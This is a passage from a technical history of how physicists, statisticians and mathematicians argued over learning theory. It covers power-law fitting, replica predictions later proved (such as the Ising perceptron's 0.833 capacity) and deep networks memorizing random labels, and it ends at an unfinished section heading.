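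Some physicists worked directly on the learning theorists' questions. Andreas Engel, Christian van den Broeck and Wolfgang Fink used the replica method to calculate the largest gap between training error and true error over all perceptrons, the quantity that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had bounded. They kept the assumed distribution but dropped the assumption of a typical student, so they could separate two sources of pessimism that the table above combines.

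The physicists' complaint now extends to newer models than the ones that prompted it. Huang and Deng write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review in a journal volume dated 2027, that classical learning theory, with its worst-case guarantees, often fails to explain how large modern networks behave in practice.

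## 1990 to 2009: Statisticians object to renamed methods and untested power laws

While learning theorists and physicists argued about proofs, statisticians complained that neural network researchers, many of them physicists, were repeating statistics under new names. In the 1990s the statistician Robert Tibshirani wrote a joke glossary about this, which Brendan O'Connor reprinted in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* (2008). Machine learning's "weights" are statisticians' "parameters", "learning" is "fitting", and "supervised learning" is "regression" or "classification". The glossary also lists a large grant as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics, and says that machine learning researchers meet in the French Alps while statisticians meet in Las Vegas in August. One of O'Connor's readers replied that the two sums did not pay for the same things, because the computer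 scientists he had known at Carnegie Mellon used their grants to buy themselves out of teaching.

### How exact the matches are

The complaint reached print in 1994, when Cheng and Titterington (1994) introduced statisticians to neural networks in *Neural Networks: A Review from a Statistical Perspective* and pointed out the links with statistical methods. Replying in the same journal in *Comment*, Bienenstock and Geman (1994) agreed that the popular networks were variations on common statistical themes. They were puzzled that the networks attracted military money and top science students while statistics departments struggled to recruit. They also noticed that prominent theoretical physicists had taken up the field as "a kind of second career". Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, placed neural networks within a wider class of flexible nonlinear regression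 methods and observed that the ones statisticians had invented were much less widely known.

Some of the matches are exact only in special cases. A network without a hidden layer can pass its weighted sum s through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If it minimizes the usual logarithmic penalty, this is logistic regression, an older statistical method. A network with a hidden layer is no longer equivalent, because it learns the features as well as the regression that uses them. Another of O'Connor's readers blamed physicists for a third name for logistic regression, "maximum entropy".

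Weight decay, a way to stop a network from fitting noise, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard published in 1970, chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ|w|²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. One step of gradient descent on this expression, with step size η, replaces w by (1 − 2ηλ)w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the squared error. The factor (1 − 2ηλ) is weight decay, so for a linear network with squared error the two methods lead to the same weights. A network with hidden layers may have many minima instead of one ridge solution. The methods also differ under Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each part of the gradient. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter showed that under Adam the ridge penalty shrinks some weights less than others, whereas weight decay shrinks them all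 by the same fraction.

Donald Specht's general regression neural network of 1991 is a clearer case of reinvention. It predicts a weighted average of the training outputs, in which nearby examples count most:

prediction at x = Σ yᵢ K(x − xᵢ) / Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here K is a bell-shaped function. Warren Sarle worked at the statistical software company SAS and maintained a long FAQ about neural networks. He listed Specht's network beside two 1964 papers in which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson had separately proposed the same formula. Bienenstock and Geman made a similar remark about radial basis function networks, which they called kernel regression "with a picture". That match is looser because these networks usually have fewer bell-shaped functions than examples and fit the functions' heights by least squares.

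The Boltzmann machine, introduced in 1985 as a random version of Hopfield's network, owes the most to physics. The probability of each joint state of its units falls exponentially with that state's energy, and training adjusts the weights until pairs of units agree as often in the model as in the data. Cheng and Titterington identified this procedure with a version of iterative proportional fitting, which statisticians use on tables of counts. If the data include the state of every unit, both procedures have the same target model. But iterative proportional fitting in its basic form works through every cell of a table with one cell per joint state, and a hundred two-state units have about 10³⁰ joint states. The machine's inventors instead used simulation to estimate how often units agree in the model, as physicists do for magnets. They also allowed hidden units, whose states are not in the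 data. With hidden units, several different sets of weights may fit equally well.

All of Specht's network was therefore already known, but only the simplest forms of the other methods were. The statisticians objected to the methods, not to the physicists' calculations about them. Calling weights "parameters", for example, does not yield Gardner's formula for capacity with a margin.

### What statisticians missed

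Some statisticians blamed their own field. In a 1997 lecture that O'Connor quotes, Jerome Friedman listed pattern recognition, neural networks and graphical models among the subjects that had important beginnings in statistics but that statisticians then mostly ignored. He thought many of the rival fields would have been part of statistics if statisticians had accepted computing as a basic tool. Machine learning later influenced statistics too. RStudio's *A Postcard from JSM* (2017) reports a talk in which Tibshirani defined statistical learning as a branch of statistics "born in response to Machine Learning".

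Statisticians who recognized a network as a statistical model still could not predict how well it would work. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat classed the usual networks as nonparametric regression estimators, which assume little about the shape of the answer. Such estimators need many examples because a flexible model also fits the noise in its data. The three researchers concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, and that designers would have to build in the important properties. Bienenstock and Geman repeated the argument in 1994, noting that simple nearest-neighbor methods did nearly as well as networks on handwritten digits. They thought it almost impossible for a network to learn to recognize objects in any pose or lighting from a realistic number of examples.

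Networks later learned to do this from much larger datasets. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, calls the 1992 forecast completely wrong, though he admits he has the advantage of hindsight. He also thinks the glossary has the problem backwards, because deep learning uses old statistical words for a very different process. For example, a statistician expects mixing data from different sources to make fitting harder, but a language model usually benefits from more varied text. The 1992 argument depended on the size of the training set, so the growth of datasets explains part of the error, but not why networks with far more weights than examples avoided following the noise.

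The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a position between the two in *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019). He counts neural networks as statistical models, but says people fit them differently. A Bayesian would want to explore every set of weights that the data make plausible, but in a network these sets form too many separate peaks, so practitioners use approximations and judge them by their predictions. The larger claim of ownership continues in *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), which presents the core of AI as statistical from the beginning.

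### Breiman's questions

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, contributed another comment to the 1994 discussion. Talk of imitating the brain had put him off neural networks, but five years of attending meetings and refereeing papers changed his mind. He found that most people in the field would use any method that worked, including his own decision trees. He wrote that statisticians first asked one another about the data model behind an analysis, while neural network researchers asked about its accuracy. Breiman preferred the second question, and joked that these researchers were lucky to lack formal statistical training. The one serious gap he found was that almost nobody systematically studied when one method would work better than another.

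In a 1995 essay about refereeing for NIPS (now NeurIPS), Breiman, a leading statistician, complained that papers increasingly emphasized mathematical theory. He did not think such theory was critical to the development of machine learning. He gave the example of spectral analysis, which separates a signal into frequencies. Norbert Wiener and others had supplied the theory, but the method entered statistical practice only after John Tukey's heuristic work. Breiman was closer on this point to the physicists than to the learning theorists. He wanted scientific inquiry instead, by which he meant simulations, comparisons of methods, mathematical heuristics and simplified analogies such as the Ising model, the physicists' standard toy model of a magnet.

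He also listed questions he thought researchers should be answering, such as why networks with very many parameters do not overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, and why backpropagation does not get stuck in poor solutions. Twenty-five years later, the physicist Lenka Zdeborová's *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* quoted these questions as still open.

Breiman (2001) estimated that only 2% of statisticians judged models by predictive accuracy alone. He argued that the rest had produced irrelevant theory and missed interesting problems by insisting on models of how the data arose. Bradley Efron replied that this looked like an argument for black boxes and against scientific insight. According to Barak, Efron later conceded that Breiman had foreseen the rise of prediction algorithms better than he had.

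### Who invented preferential attachment

Physicists were more directly the target in a dispute over networks. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, physicists at the University of Notre Dame, reported in *Science* that the number of links per node in several large networks seemed to follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with k links fell as k^(−α), where the exponent α is a constant. They explained this by preferential attachment, in which new nodes in a growing network are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

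Suppose nodes join one at a time and each brings m links. After t nodes have joined, the network has mt links with 2mt ends. A node with k links has k of these ends, so each of the next m links reaches it with probability k/(2mt), and it gains links at an average rate of k/(2t). A node that joined at time s therefore has about m√(t/s) links. It has more than k only if it joined before time t(m/k)², so the share of nodes with more than k links is (m/k)². The share with exactly k links then falls as 1/k³, an exponent of 3. This derivation is heuristic because it treats every node as if it gained links at the average rate. Béla Bollobás and colleagues proved the exponent for a precisely defined version of the model in 2001.

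The statistician Udny Yule had used almost the same mechanism in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain very many species. In 1955 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, generalized it to word frequencies and city sizes. In Simon's model, the next word of a text is new with probability a and otherwise repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to its past use. This produces a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1 − a). In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who had trained as a physicist, applied the idea to citation networks. In his model, a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to one plus the number it already has. If the average paper cites m others, the exponent is 2 + 1/m.

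Simon's formula gives Barabási and Albert's result, as Stefan Bornholdt and Holger Ebel pointed out in 2001. When each new node brings one link, one end of the link belongs to the new node and the other to an old node chosen in proportion to its links. If link ends are treated as words in Simon's model, half of them are new, so a = 1/2 and the exponent is 3. The exponents in the older models can vary, while Barabási and Albert's model always gives 3, although they had measured about 2.1 for the web and 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together.

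The mechanism was thus a reinvention, and the 1999 article did not mention Yule, Simon or Price. The physicists mostly added work on networks. They proposed a single explanation for systems as different as the web and the film industry, and they tested its two ingredients separately, finding that growth without preference gave an exponential distribution and that preference without growth gave no lasting power law. Other physicists then worked out consequences, for example that a disease can persist in an infinitely large network with an exponent of 3 or less, however weakly it spreads. Few scientists had known of Price's model before 1999, and the rediscovery led far more of them to take up the idea.

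Sociologists, who had studied social networks for decades, had similar complaints. In 2004, Phillip Bonacich reviewed popular books by Barabási and another newcomer, Duncan Watts, under the title "The Invasion of the Physicists".

### Testing for a power law

The evidence for many of these power laws was a histogram plotted on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line on such axes, so researchers drew a line through the histogram and read the exponent from the line's slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, trace this practice to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century. They came from computer science, statistics and physics respectively, and proposed a four-step alternative, which was published in a journal in 2009.

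The first step estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. A power law usually holds only above some cutoff, x_min. For n values above it, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

If the values are 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80 and the cutoff is 10, dividing each value by the cutoff gives 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8. The natural logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.46, so α = 1 + 6/4.46 = 2.35. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n, or 0.55, which is large because there are only six values.

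A histogram of the same values with bins of width 10 has counts of 3, 1, 1 and 1, plus four empty bins that drop out because zero has no logarithm. A least-squares line through the remaining points gives an exponent of 0.53. Doubling the bin width changes the exponent to 1.00. A power law without an upper limit cannot have either exponent, because its total probability would be infinite. A line fitted to the cumulative plot, which shows the share of values at or above each x, gives a better estimate.

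| Method | Six values above | 10,000 simulated values, true exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram | 0.53 or 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Line through the cumulative plot | 1.87 | 2.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.35 | 2.50 |

The last column comes from Clauset and colleagues' own test. Using histogram bins that widen with x, they got 1.19 with an apparent error of only 0.02, so a researcher could not have told from the output that the answer was wrong. Their formula also gave a wrong answer, 4.46 instead of 2.5, when they applied it to whole numbers starting at 1, and they recommend a separate version for such data.

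The second step is to choose the cutoff. A researcher tries different cutoffs, fits the exponent for each, and measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The researcher then keeps the cutoff with the smallest distance. For the six values with a cutoff of 10, the distance is 0.17. A cutoff that is too low quickly distorts the exponent because it includes data that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high mainly wastes data. In their tests, the method needed about 1,000 values above the cutoff to find it reliably.

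Maximum likelihood always returns an exponent, whether or not the data follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) explains that the estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean. Six copies of the number 21.03 would therefore give the same exponent, 2.35, as six different values with that geometric mean. Plotting the data does not solve the problem either. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

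The third step therefore tests the fit. The researcher simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, repeats the whole fit on each, and records the gap between each data set and its own fit. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets with a larger gap than the real one, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. The refitting matters because the standard tables for this gap are valid only if the exponent was not estimated from the same data. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* had already supplied a corrected table in 2004, based on 10,000 simulations for each sample size. Its example was the number of papers per author in the field of complex networks.

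The fourth step compares the power law with other distributions, such as the log-normal. For each value, the researcher divides its probability under the power law by its probability under the other distribution, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results. A positive total favors the power law and a negative total favors the other distribution, provided the total is too far from zero to be due to chance.

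Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included earthquake intensities, the wealth of the richest Americans and the number of links to websites, which was one of the founding examples in the network literature. Passing was weak support, because for most of the 17 another distribution fitted about as well. They found the power law truly convincing in only one case, the frequency of words in English text.

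A physicist could answer that, with enough data, a statistical test will reject any formula that is only approximately right. Even in Barabási and Albert's model, the distribution becomes a power law only for nodes with many links. The comparison with rival formulas partly meets this objection, since it tests which of two imperfect descriptions is better. The choice of formula can also matter for the physics, because the result about diseases requires the number of links to have infinite variance, which a log-normal never has.

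The argument continued for another decade. In 2019 Anna Broido and Clauset examined nearly 1,000 networks and found the strongest level of evidence for a power law in only 4% of them. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied that year with a looser definition from statistics that allows gradual departures from an exact power law. Under that definition, they found that power laws were not rare.

Neural scaling laws, which describe a network's error as a power of its size, training data or computing power, have met a related objection. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted a well-known DeepMind law and found that one set of published estimates fitted the data poorly and had implausibly small error ranges. The 2009 test does not apply directly to such laws because it is meant for probability distributions, and these laws are curves fitted to measured errors.

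## 2003 to 2024: Which physics predictions about learning were later proved

Statisticians tested physicists' power laws against data, but mathematicians could test replica calculations more strictly, because these give exact numbers that a proof can confirm or refute. By 2026, mathematicians had settled enough of these calculations to show how much the lack of rigor had mattered.

One of the best-known predicted values was wrong. Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation gave the ±1 perceptron a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27 patterns per weight. The true capacity cannot exceed one pattern per weight, because the 2ᴺ possible vectors of N weights can produce at most 2ᴺ of the 2ᵖ possible labelings of p patterns. The probability that some weight vector reproduces a random labeling is therefore at most 2ᴺ⁻ᵖ, which is less than one in 130 million for 100 weights and 127 patterns.

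Gardner and Derrida's algebra behind 1.27 was sound. Nakajima (2025) proved in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* that the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution below 4/π (about 1.27) and none at or above that value. But 4/π is not the capacity, because solutions with ±1 weights stop existing at a lower value, where the logarithm of their number reaches zero.

Krauth and Mézard used this criterion in 1989. In their calculation, the typical logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, is

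E ln 2cosh(t√ψ) − ψ(1 − q)/2 + α E ln H(t√(q/(1 − q)))

Here α, t, H and the overlap q mean the same as in Gardner's formula for the sphere, and ψ measures how strongly the patterns push individual weights toward +1 or −1. q and ψ take the values at which the expression is stationary. With no patterns, q and ψ are zero and the expression equals ln 2, since all 2ᴺ weight vectors qualify. The expression reaches zero at α ≈ 0.833, where q is only about 0.56, so two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights just before the last solutions disappear. On the sphere, typical solutions become identical at capacity.

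### Thirty-seven years to prove 0.833

For N weights and p patterns, the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ⁻ᵖ, which is above 1 whenever there are fewer patterns than weights. As in Gardner's problem, a few exceptional sets of patterns dominate this average. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average is about 10³⁰, yet nearly every set of patterns has no solution.

For a long time mathematicians could prove only that the capacity was neither 0 nor 1. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche showed in 1998 that it lies between γ and 1 − γ for some positive constant γ. Michel Talagrand proved Krauth and Mézard's formula when there are few patterns per weight. *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, by Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, studied the same case with more general ways of scoring how well a weight vector fits a pattern. None of these results came close to the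 capacity.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, approached it from below. They started from a standard inequality for a count X that is never negative:

P(X > 0) ≥ (E X)² / E(X²)

If X varies little from one set of patterns to another, the right-hand side stays away from zero and a solution exists with positive probability. The total number of solutions varies far too much, because the solutions lie around a center whose position depends on the patterns, and unusual positions dominate both averages. Ding and Sun therefore used the TAP equations, which the physicists Thouless, Anderson and Palmer had introduced for spin glasses in 1977. Applying these equations repeatedly gives an approximation to the center. Ding and Sun held that approximation fixed and counted only the solutions in a prescribed relation to it. They could ignore the other solutions because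 a lower bound requires only that one solution exist.

Their theorem guaranteed only that, below 0.833 patterns per weight, the probability of a solution stays above some positive constant, which need not be close to 1. The proof also assumed that an explicit function of one variable is negative everywhere except at two points. They had checked this assumption only by ordinary numerical integration. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, and later Nakajima and Sun removed the first limitation by proving that the probability of a solution drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of patterns increases over a narrow range.

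An upper bound is harder to prove because it must account for every solution. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) uses an artificial model in which the solution of the TAP equations is chosen first and the patterns are then drawn at random from those consistent with it. Fixing the TAP solution makes the average number of weight vectors that fit the patterns manageable. Huang then proved that anything exponentially unlikely in the artificial model is also exponentially unlikely in the real one. Above 0.833, it is exponentially unlikely that any weight vector fits the patterns, provided that a certain function of two variables is never positive, as plots suggested. Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov had just proved an upper bound of 0.847 without such a condition.

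The proof of 0.833 was complete in 2024 except for two statements about explicit functions. Shmalo (2026) proved both that July in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, with AI systems doing most of the work. The proof's computer programs used interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number so that rounding cannot hide a change of sign. Huang's condition covers an infinite plane, which no program can search cell by cell, so Shmalo changed coordinates to fit the plane into a bounded region and divided that region into small cells. This method fails near the point where Huang's function is exactly zero. There, Shmalo showed that an upper bound on the function curves downward along every ray from that point. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, and the result also covers the ±1 patterns that Krauth and Mézard had assumed.

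The rigorous work also contained errors. Some constants in Ding and Sun's preprint failed the interval check, although the argument worked with corrected ones. Early versions of Shmalo's programs contained a faulty integration rule and a wrong sign. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that a given formula is evaluated correctly, so it could not detect either mistake. Comparison with independent numerical calculations exposed both, and physicists check heuristic derivations in much the same way.

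A related model shows that much of the difficulty came from the moving center. In the symmetric perceptron, introduced in 2019, a weight vector fits a pattern if the weighted sum is close enough to zero, whether positive or negative. Reversing the sign of every weight turns one solution into another, so the center of the solutions is always at zero. Mathematicians had proved this model's capacity by 2021.

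### Parisi's formula and the interpolation method

Giorgio Parisi's spin-glass formula was the most famous unproved replica result. It describes the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which N spins are each +1 or −1 and every pair has a random coupling that favors agreement or disagreement. The model has no examples to learn from, but its mathematics is close to that of learning. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, explains that because the data are random, the training error is a random function of a learning model's parameters. Spin-glass theory studies the lowest points of such functions.

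David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick assumed replica symmetry in 1975 and found a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible for ±1 spins. The same problem later arose for ±1 weights. Parisi's solution, published in 1979 and 1980, allowed the overlap between two typical states to take a range of values instead of one. It raised the calculated lowest energy per spin from about −0.798 to about −0.763.

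Francesco Guerra found a way to obtain such formulas without replicas. The quantity to calculate is F, the average logarithm of the sum of e^(−β × energy) over all 2ᴺ states, divided by N, where β is one over the temperature. Guerra's method mixes the real model with an easy one in which each spin feels only its own random field. The real couplings are multiplied by √t and the fields by √(1 − t), so the mixture changes from the easy model at t = 0 to the real one at t = 1. At t = 0 the spins are independent and F takes one line to compute. Because the couplings are Gaussian, the rate of change with t has a simple form, and adding it up from 0 to 1 gives, for large N,

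F = E ln 2cosh(βz√q) + β²(1 − q)²/4 − (β²/4) × average of (R − q)²

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, and q can be any number from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of the fields in the easy model. R is the overlap of two states drawn independently from the mixture with the same couplings and fields, and the average covers all stages from t = 0 to t = 1.

The first two terms are the replica-symmetric answer. The last term is never positive, so this answer is at least as large as F and equals it only if R stays at q. The interpolation method therefore writes the error from assuming that all pairs of copies have the same overlap as a term that mathematicians can try to bound. It doesn't require a fractional number of copies or an exchange of limits.

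In 2003 Guerra replaced the independent fields with a hierarchy of them and proved that Parisi's formula is an upper bound on F at every temperature. In 2006 Talagrand completed the proof of the formula by showing that the remaining error vanishes for the best choice of hierarchy.

Guerra's argument works because (R − q)² is never negative. If the spins instead form two groups and interact only across groups, the error is an average of (R₁ − q₁)(R₂ − q₂), with one overlap for each group, and it can have either sign. Perceptrons have this layout. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) rewrites the perceptron as two interacting groups, the ±1 weights and a set of auxiliary variables, one for each pattern. Guerra's argument therefore does not carry over directly to perceptrons.

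### The jump to perfect learning

The difficulty disappears in one important setting, where a ±1 student learns from a ±1 teacher. The replica calculation then gives a sudden drop to zero error at about 1.245 examples per weight, which Géza Györgyi predicted in 1990. The drop comes when the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, reaches zero, a criterion similar to the one for 0.833. Here, though, at least one solution always remains, because the teacher itself fits every example.

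In 2019, Jean Barbier and colleagues published a proof of the underlying formula for a broad class of models in which a single weighted sum determines each label. They varied q along the path from the easy model to the real one, choosing it at each stage to make the error term vanish. This required proving that the overlap is nearly constant, which follows from a symmetry of the teacher-student model. If the student knows how the teacher's weights were generated, then given the examples, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another random weight vector the student might draw. Gabrié and colleagues say this symmetry makes the replica-symmetric assumption correct. The perceptron storage problem lacks this symmetry because its labels are random and don't come from a teacher.

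The proof established a formula, and evaluating it numerically gives 1.245 as the number of examples per weight that determines the teacher. This replaced the 1.448 that Haussler and colleagues had proved sufficient in the 1990s. Approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that Barbier and colleagues also analyzed, finds the teacher only from about 1.49 examples per weight, so between 1.245 and about 1.49 it fails even though the data determine the teacher.

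### Satisfiability

A random satisfiability problem has N yes-or-no variables and many clauses, each of which forbids one combination of values for k randomly chosen variables. A solution must obey every clause, much as a perceptron must fit every pattern. When k is large, the average number of solutions falls below 1 at about 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.35 clauses per variable. As with the perceptron, solutions typically cease to exist at a lower ratio than this.

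In 2002 Mézard, Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used the cavity method to predict the satisfiability threshold of random k-SAT. In their picture, the solutions form many separate clusters, and the threshold is the point where the logarithm of the number of clusters reaches zero. For large k this is about 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.85. Ding, Allan Sly and Sun announced a proof for large k in 2014, and the journal version appeared in 2022. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, lists the proof as one of two recent breakthroughs that prompted a survey of the field.

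The theorem applies only when k is above some constant, which Ding, Sly and Sun did not specify. This is a serious restriction, because the cavity method makes the most practical difference when k is small. At k = 10, the average-count estimate is about 709.4 clauses per variable and the physicists' formula gives about 708.9, so the simple estimate is already nearly right. At k = 3, the figures are 5.19 and 4.27.

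### The record

The table includes the perceptron with real-valued weights for comparison. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof for that case relies on the allowed weights forming a convex region, which is true only if the required margin is zero or positive.

| Prediction | Year | Outcome | Year of proof | Remaining conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-glass energy from replica symmetry | 1975 | Wrong at low temperature | Negative entropy rules it out | Correct at high temperature |
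| Parisi's spin-glass formula | 1979–80 | Correct | 2006 | None for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model |
| ±1 perceptron stores 1.27N patterns | 1988 | Wrong | Counting rules it out | None |
| Capacity of the real-valued perceptron with a margin | 1988 | Correct | 2001 | Margin zero or positive |
| ±1 perceptron stores 0.833N patterns | 1989 | Correct | 2018 and 2024, completed in 2026 | Zero margin, independent random patterns |
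| Jump to perfect learning at 1.245N examples | 1990 | Correct | 2019 | Independent random inputs, student knows how the teacher arose |
| Satisfiability thresholds | 2002 | Correct for large k | 2014, published 2022 | k above an unspecified constant |

The correct predictions are impressive because they are so specific. A lucky guess is very unlikely to give 0.833, and the proofs reached the same numbers through arguments other than the replica calculation. Several also relied on physicists' ideas, including the TAP equations and the clusters of solutions, so the heuristic work helped mathematicians find the proofs.

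But the table cannot show how often replica calculations are right, because mathematicians choose what to work on, and few would spend years on a prediction they expected to be false. Lists of physics successes also rarely mention failures such as those Mourrat describes in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula*, where direct generalizations of the formula give invalid predictions for other spin-glass models. A fair success rate would require drawing calculations at random from the journals of the time and checking whether each was correct.

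Both failures in the table also produced a negative entropy, an obvious sign of error, so physicists noticed the mistakes and corrected them themselves. An error that made a learning curve 20% too low would give no such sign, and only a proof or a good simulation would reveal it. This is a reason to trust replica results less when neither exists.

### From random data to trained networks

Nearly all of these theorems concern independent random data and models with a single layer of weights. Even there, a complete proof about typical solutions may not describe what training produces. Gabrié and colleagues review evidence that, in small networks that classify random patterns, efficient algorithms do not find the most numerous solutions. The algorithms seem to end up in rare regions where many solutions lie close together.

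In the 2010s, physicists and computer scientists argued that large deep networks have few bad local minima, because their training error resembles the energy of a spin glass. Huang and Deng note that this argument assumes independent variables and redundant parameters, and that these assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures. Proving more about spin glasses would not resolve this doubt, which is about whether a spin glass is a good model of these networks.

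In 2023 Gabrié and colleagues described networks with several layers of comparable width as a major challenge for statistical physics. Physicists have since made progress, mostly through heuristic derivations. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) treats the output of a multi-layer network as an energy and uses the replica method, in the limit of infinite width, to study how it varies with the input. The results apply only to networks with random weights, before any training. Barbier and colleagues (2025) came closer to describing learning. They calculated the lowest error a student can achieve when its teacher is a multi-layer network as wide as its input. Their calculation also uses the replica method and is not a proof.

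At least one such prediction has been proved. In 2024 Antoine Maillard and colleagues derived a formula for the best possible error of a two-layer network that squares each hidden unit's weighted sum and adds the results. Yizhou Xu, Maillard and colleagues proved the formula in 2025. The proof was possible because squaring makes the output a linear function of a single matrix built from the weights, which reduces the problem to estimating that matrix from random measurements. Most activation functions used in practice do not allow this simplification.

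In September 2026, OpenAI posted a proof of a Parisi-type formula for the ±1 perceptron, a single-layer model. The proof covers many ways of scoring how well a weight vector fits a pattern, not just the strict requirement that every label be right. In October, Franchini and colleagues reached the same formula through the cavity method and matched it with OpenAI's term by term. They suggest that their approach could extend to multi-layer perceptrons but have not done that calculation.

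## 2016 to 2021: Complaints that machine learning lacks theory

Engineers made deep networks the standard method for recognizing images while mathematicians were still checking physicists' calculations for single-layer networks. Nobody could explain why deep networks worked on images outside their training data. Breiman had asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters do not overfit, and an experiment in 2016 made it hard to ignore that his question was still unanswered.

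### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A random label has no connection with its picture, so a network can fit it only by memorizing that picture. Training took only a few times longer, although they had expected it to fail or slow down badly. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

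The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, with no regularization (deliberate measures against overfitting).

| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
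| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

The test results for random labels are necessarily no better than guessing. The near-perfect training results are a problem for learning theory because a network that can match almost any labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, and the standard bound then allows a test error of 100%.

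Every other measure of capacity has the same problem, because capacity depends on the network and not on the labels. A bound based only on capacity is therefore the same for true and random labels. For the small Inception network with random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. Such a bound cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. The same argument applies to uniform stability, which measures how much a learning algorithm's output can change when one training example is replaced. Two of the experimenters, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had helped develop a stability bound the year before.

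Regularization did not provide an explanation either. On ImageNet, turning off all the usual forms of regularization lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. With two of them on, the network still memorized 91% of the random labels. But on CIFAR10, AlexNet could not fit random labels once the researchers penalized large weights.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. The network first projects the points onto a line. Each hidden unit then switches on just before one of the points, so the output can be set correctly for each point in turn. This takes about 102,000 weights for their version of CIFAR10, and the smallest network in the table had 1.2 million.

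*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls the cautious optimism of early 2016, when researchers expected to find the sense in which trained networks are simple and to derive useful bounds from it. The title is an exaggeration, as the essay admits. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the experiment contradicted no theorem. Classical theory requires a limited class of functions for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a much larger class may still do well on particular data.

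They also give a simple argument that such guarantees cannot help when labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 5 percentage points between its training error and its true error, however much data it is trained on, so no bound on the gap can shrink to zero.

Many theorists turned to the idea that the training algorithm itself favors simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues had described the basic case, a linear model with more weights than examples. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest one. A model of this kind misclassified only 1.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. But when Zhang's team preprocessed the images, the error fell by half while the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390,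 so length alone does not predict performance.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this difficulty remains ten years later. In their view, appeals to simplicity are used in place of a missing proof. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to good predictions the way classical theorems do for classes of models. Even the meaning of "simple" is unclear, since the length of a model's description depends on the language used to describe it.

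### Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed noise

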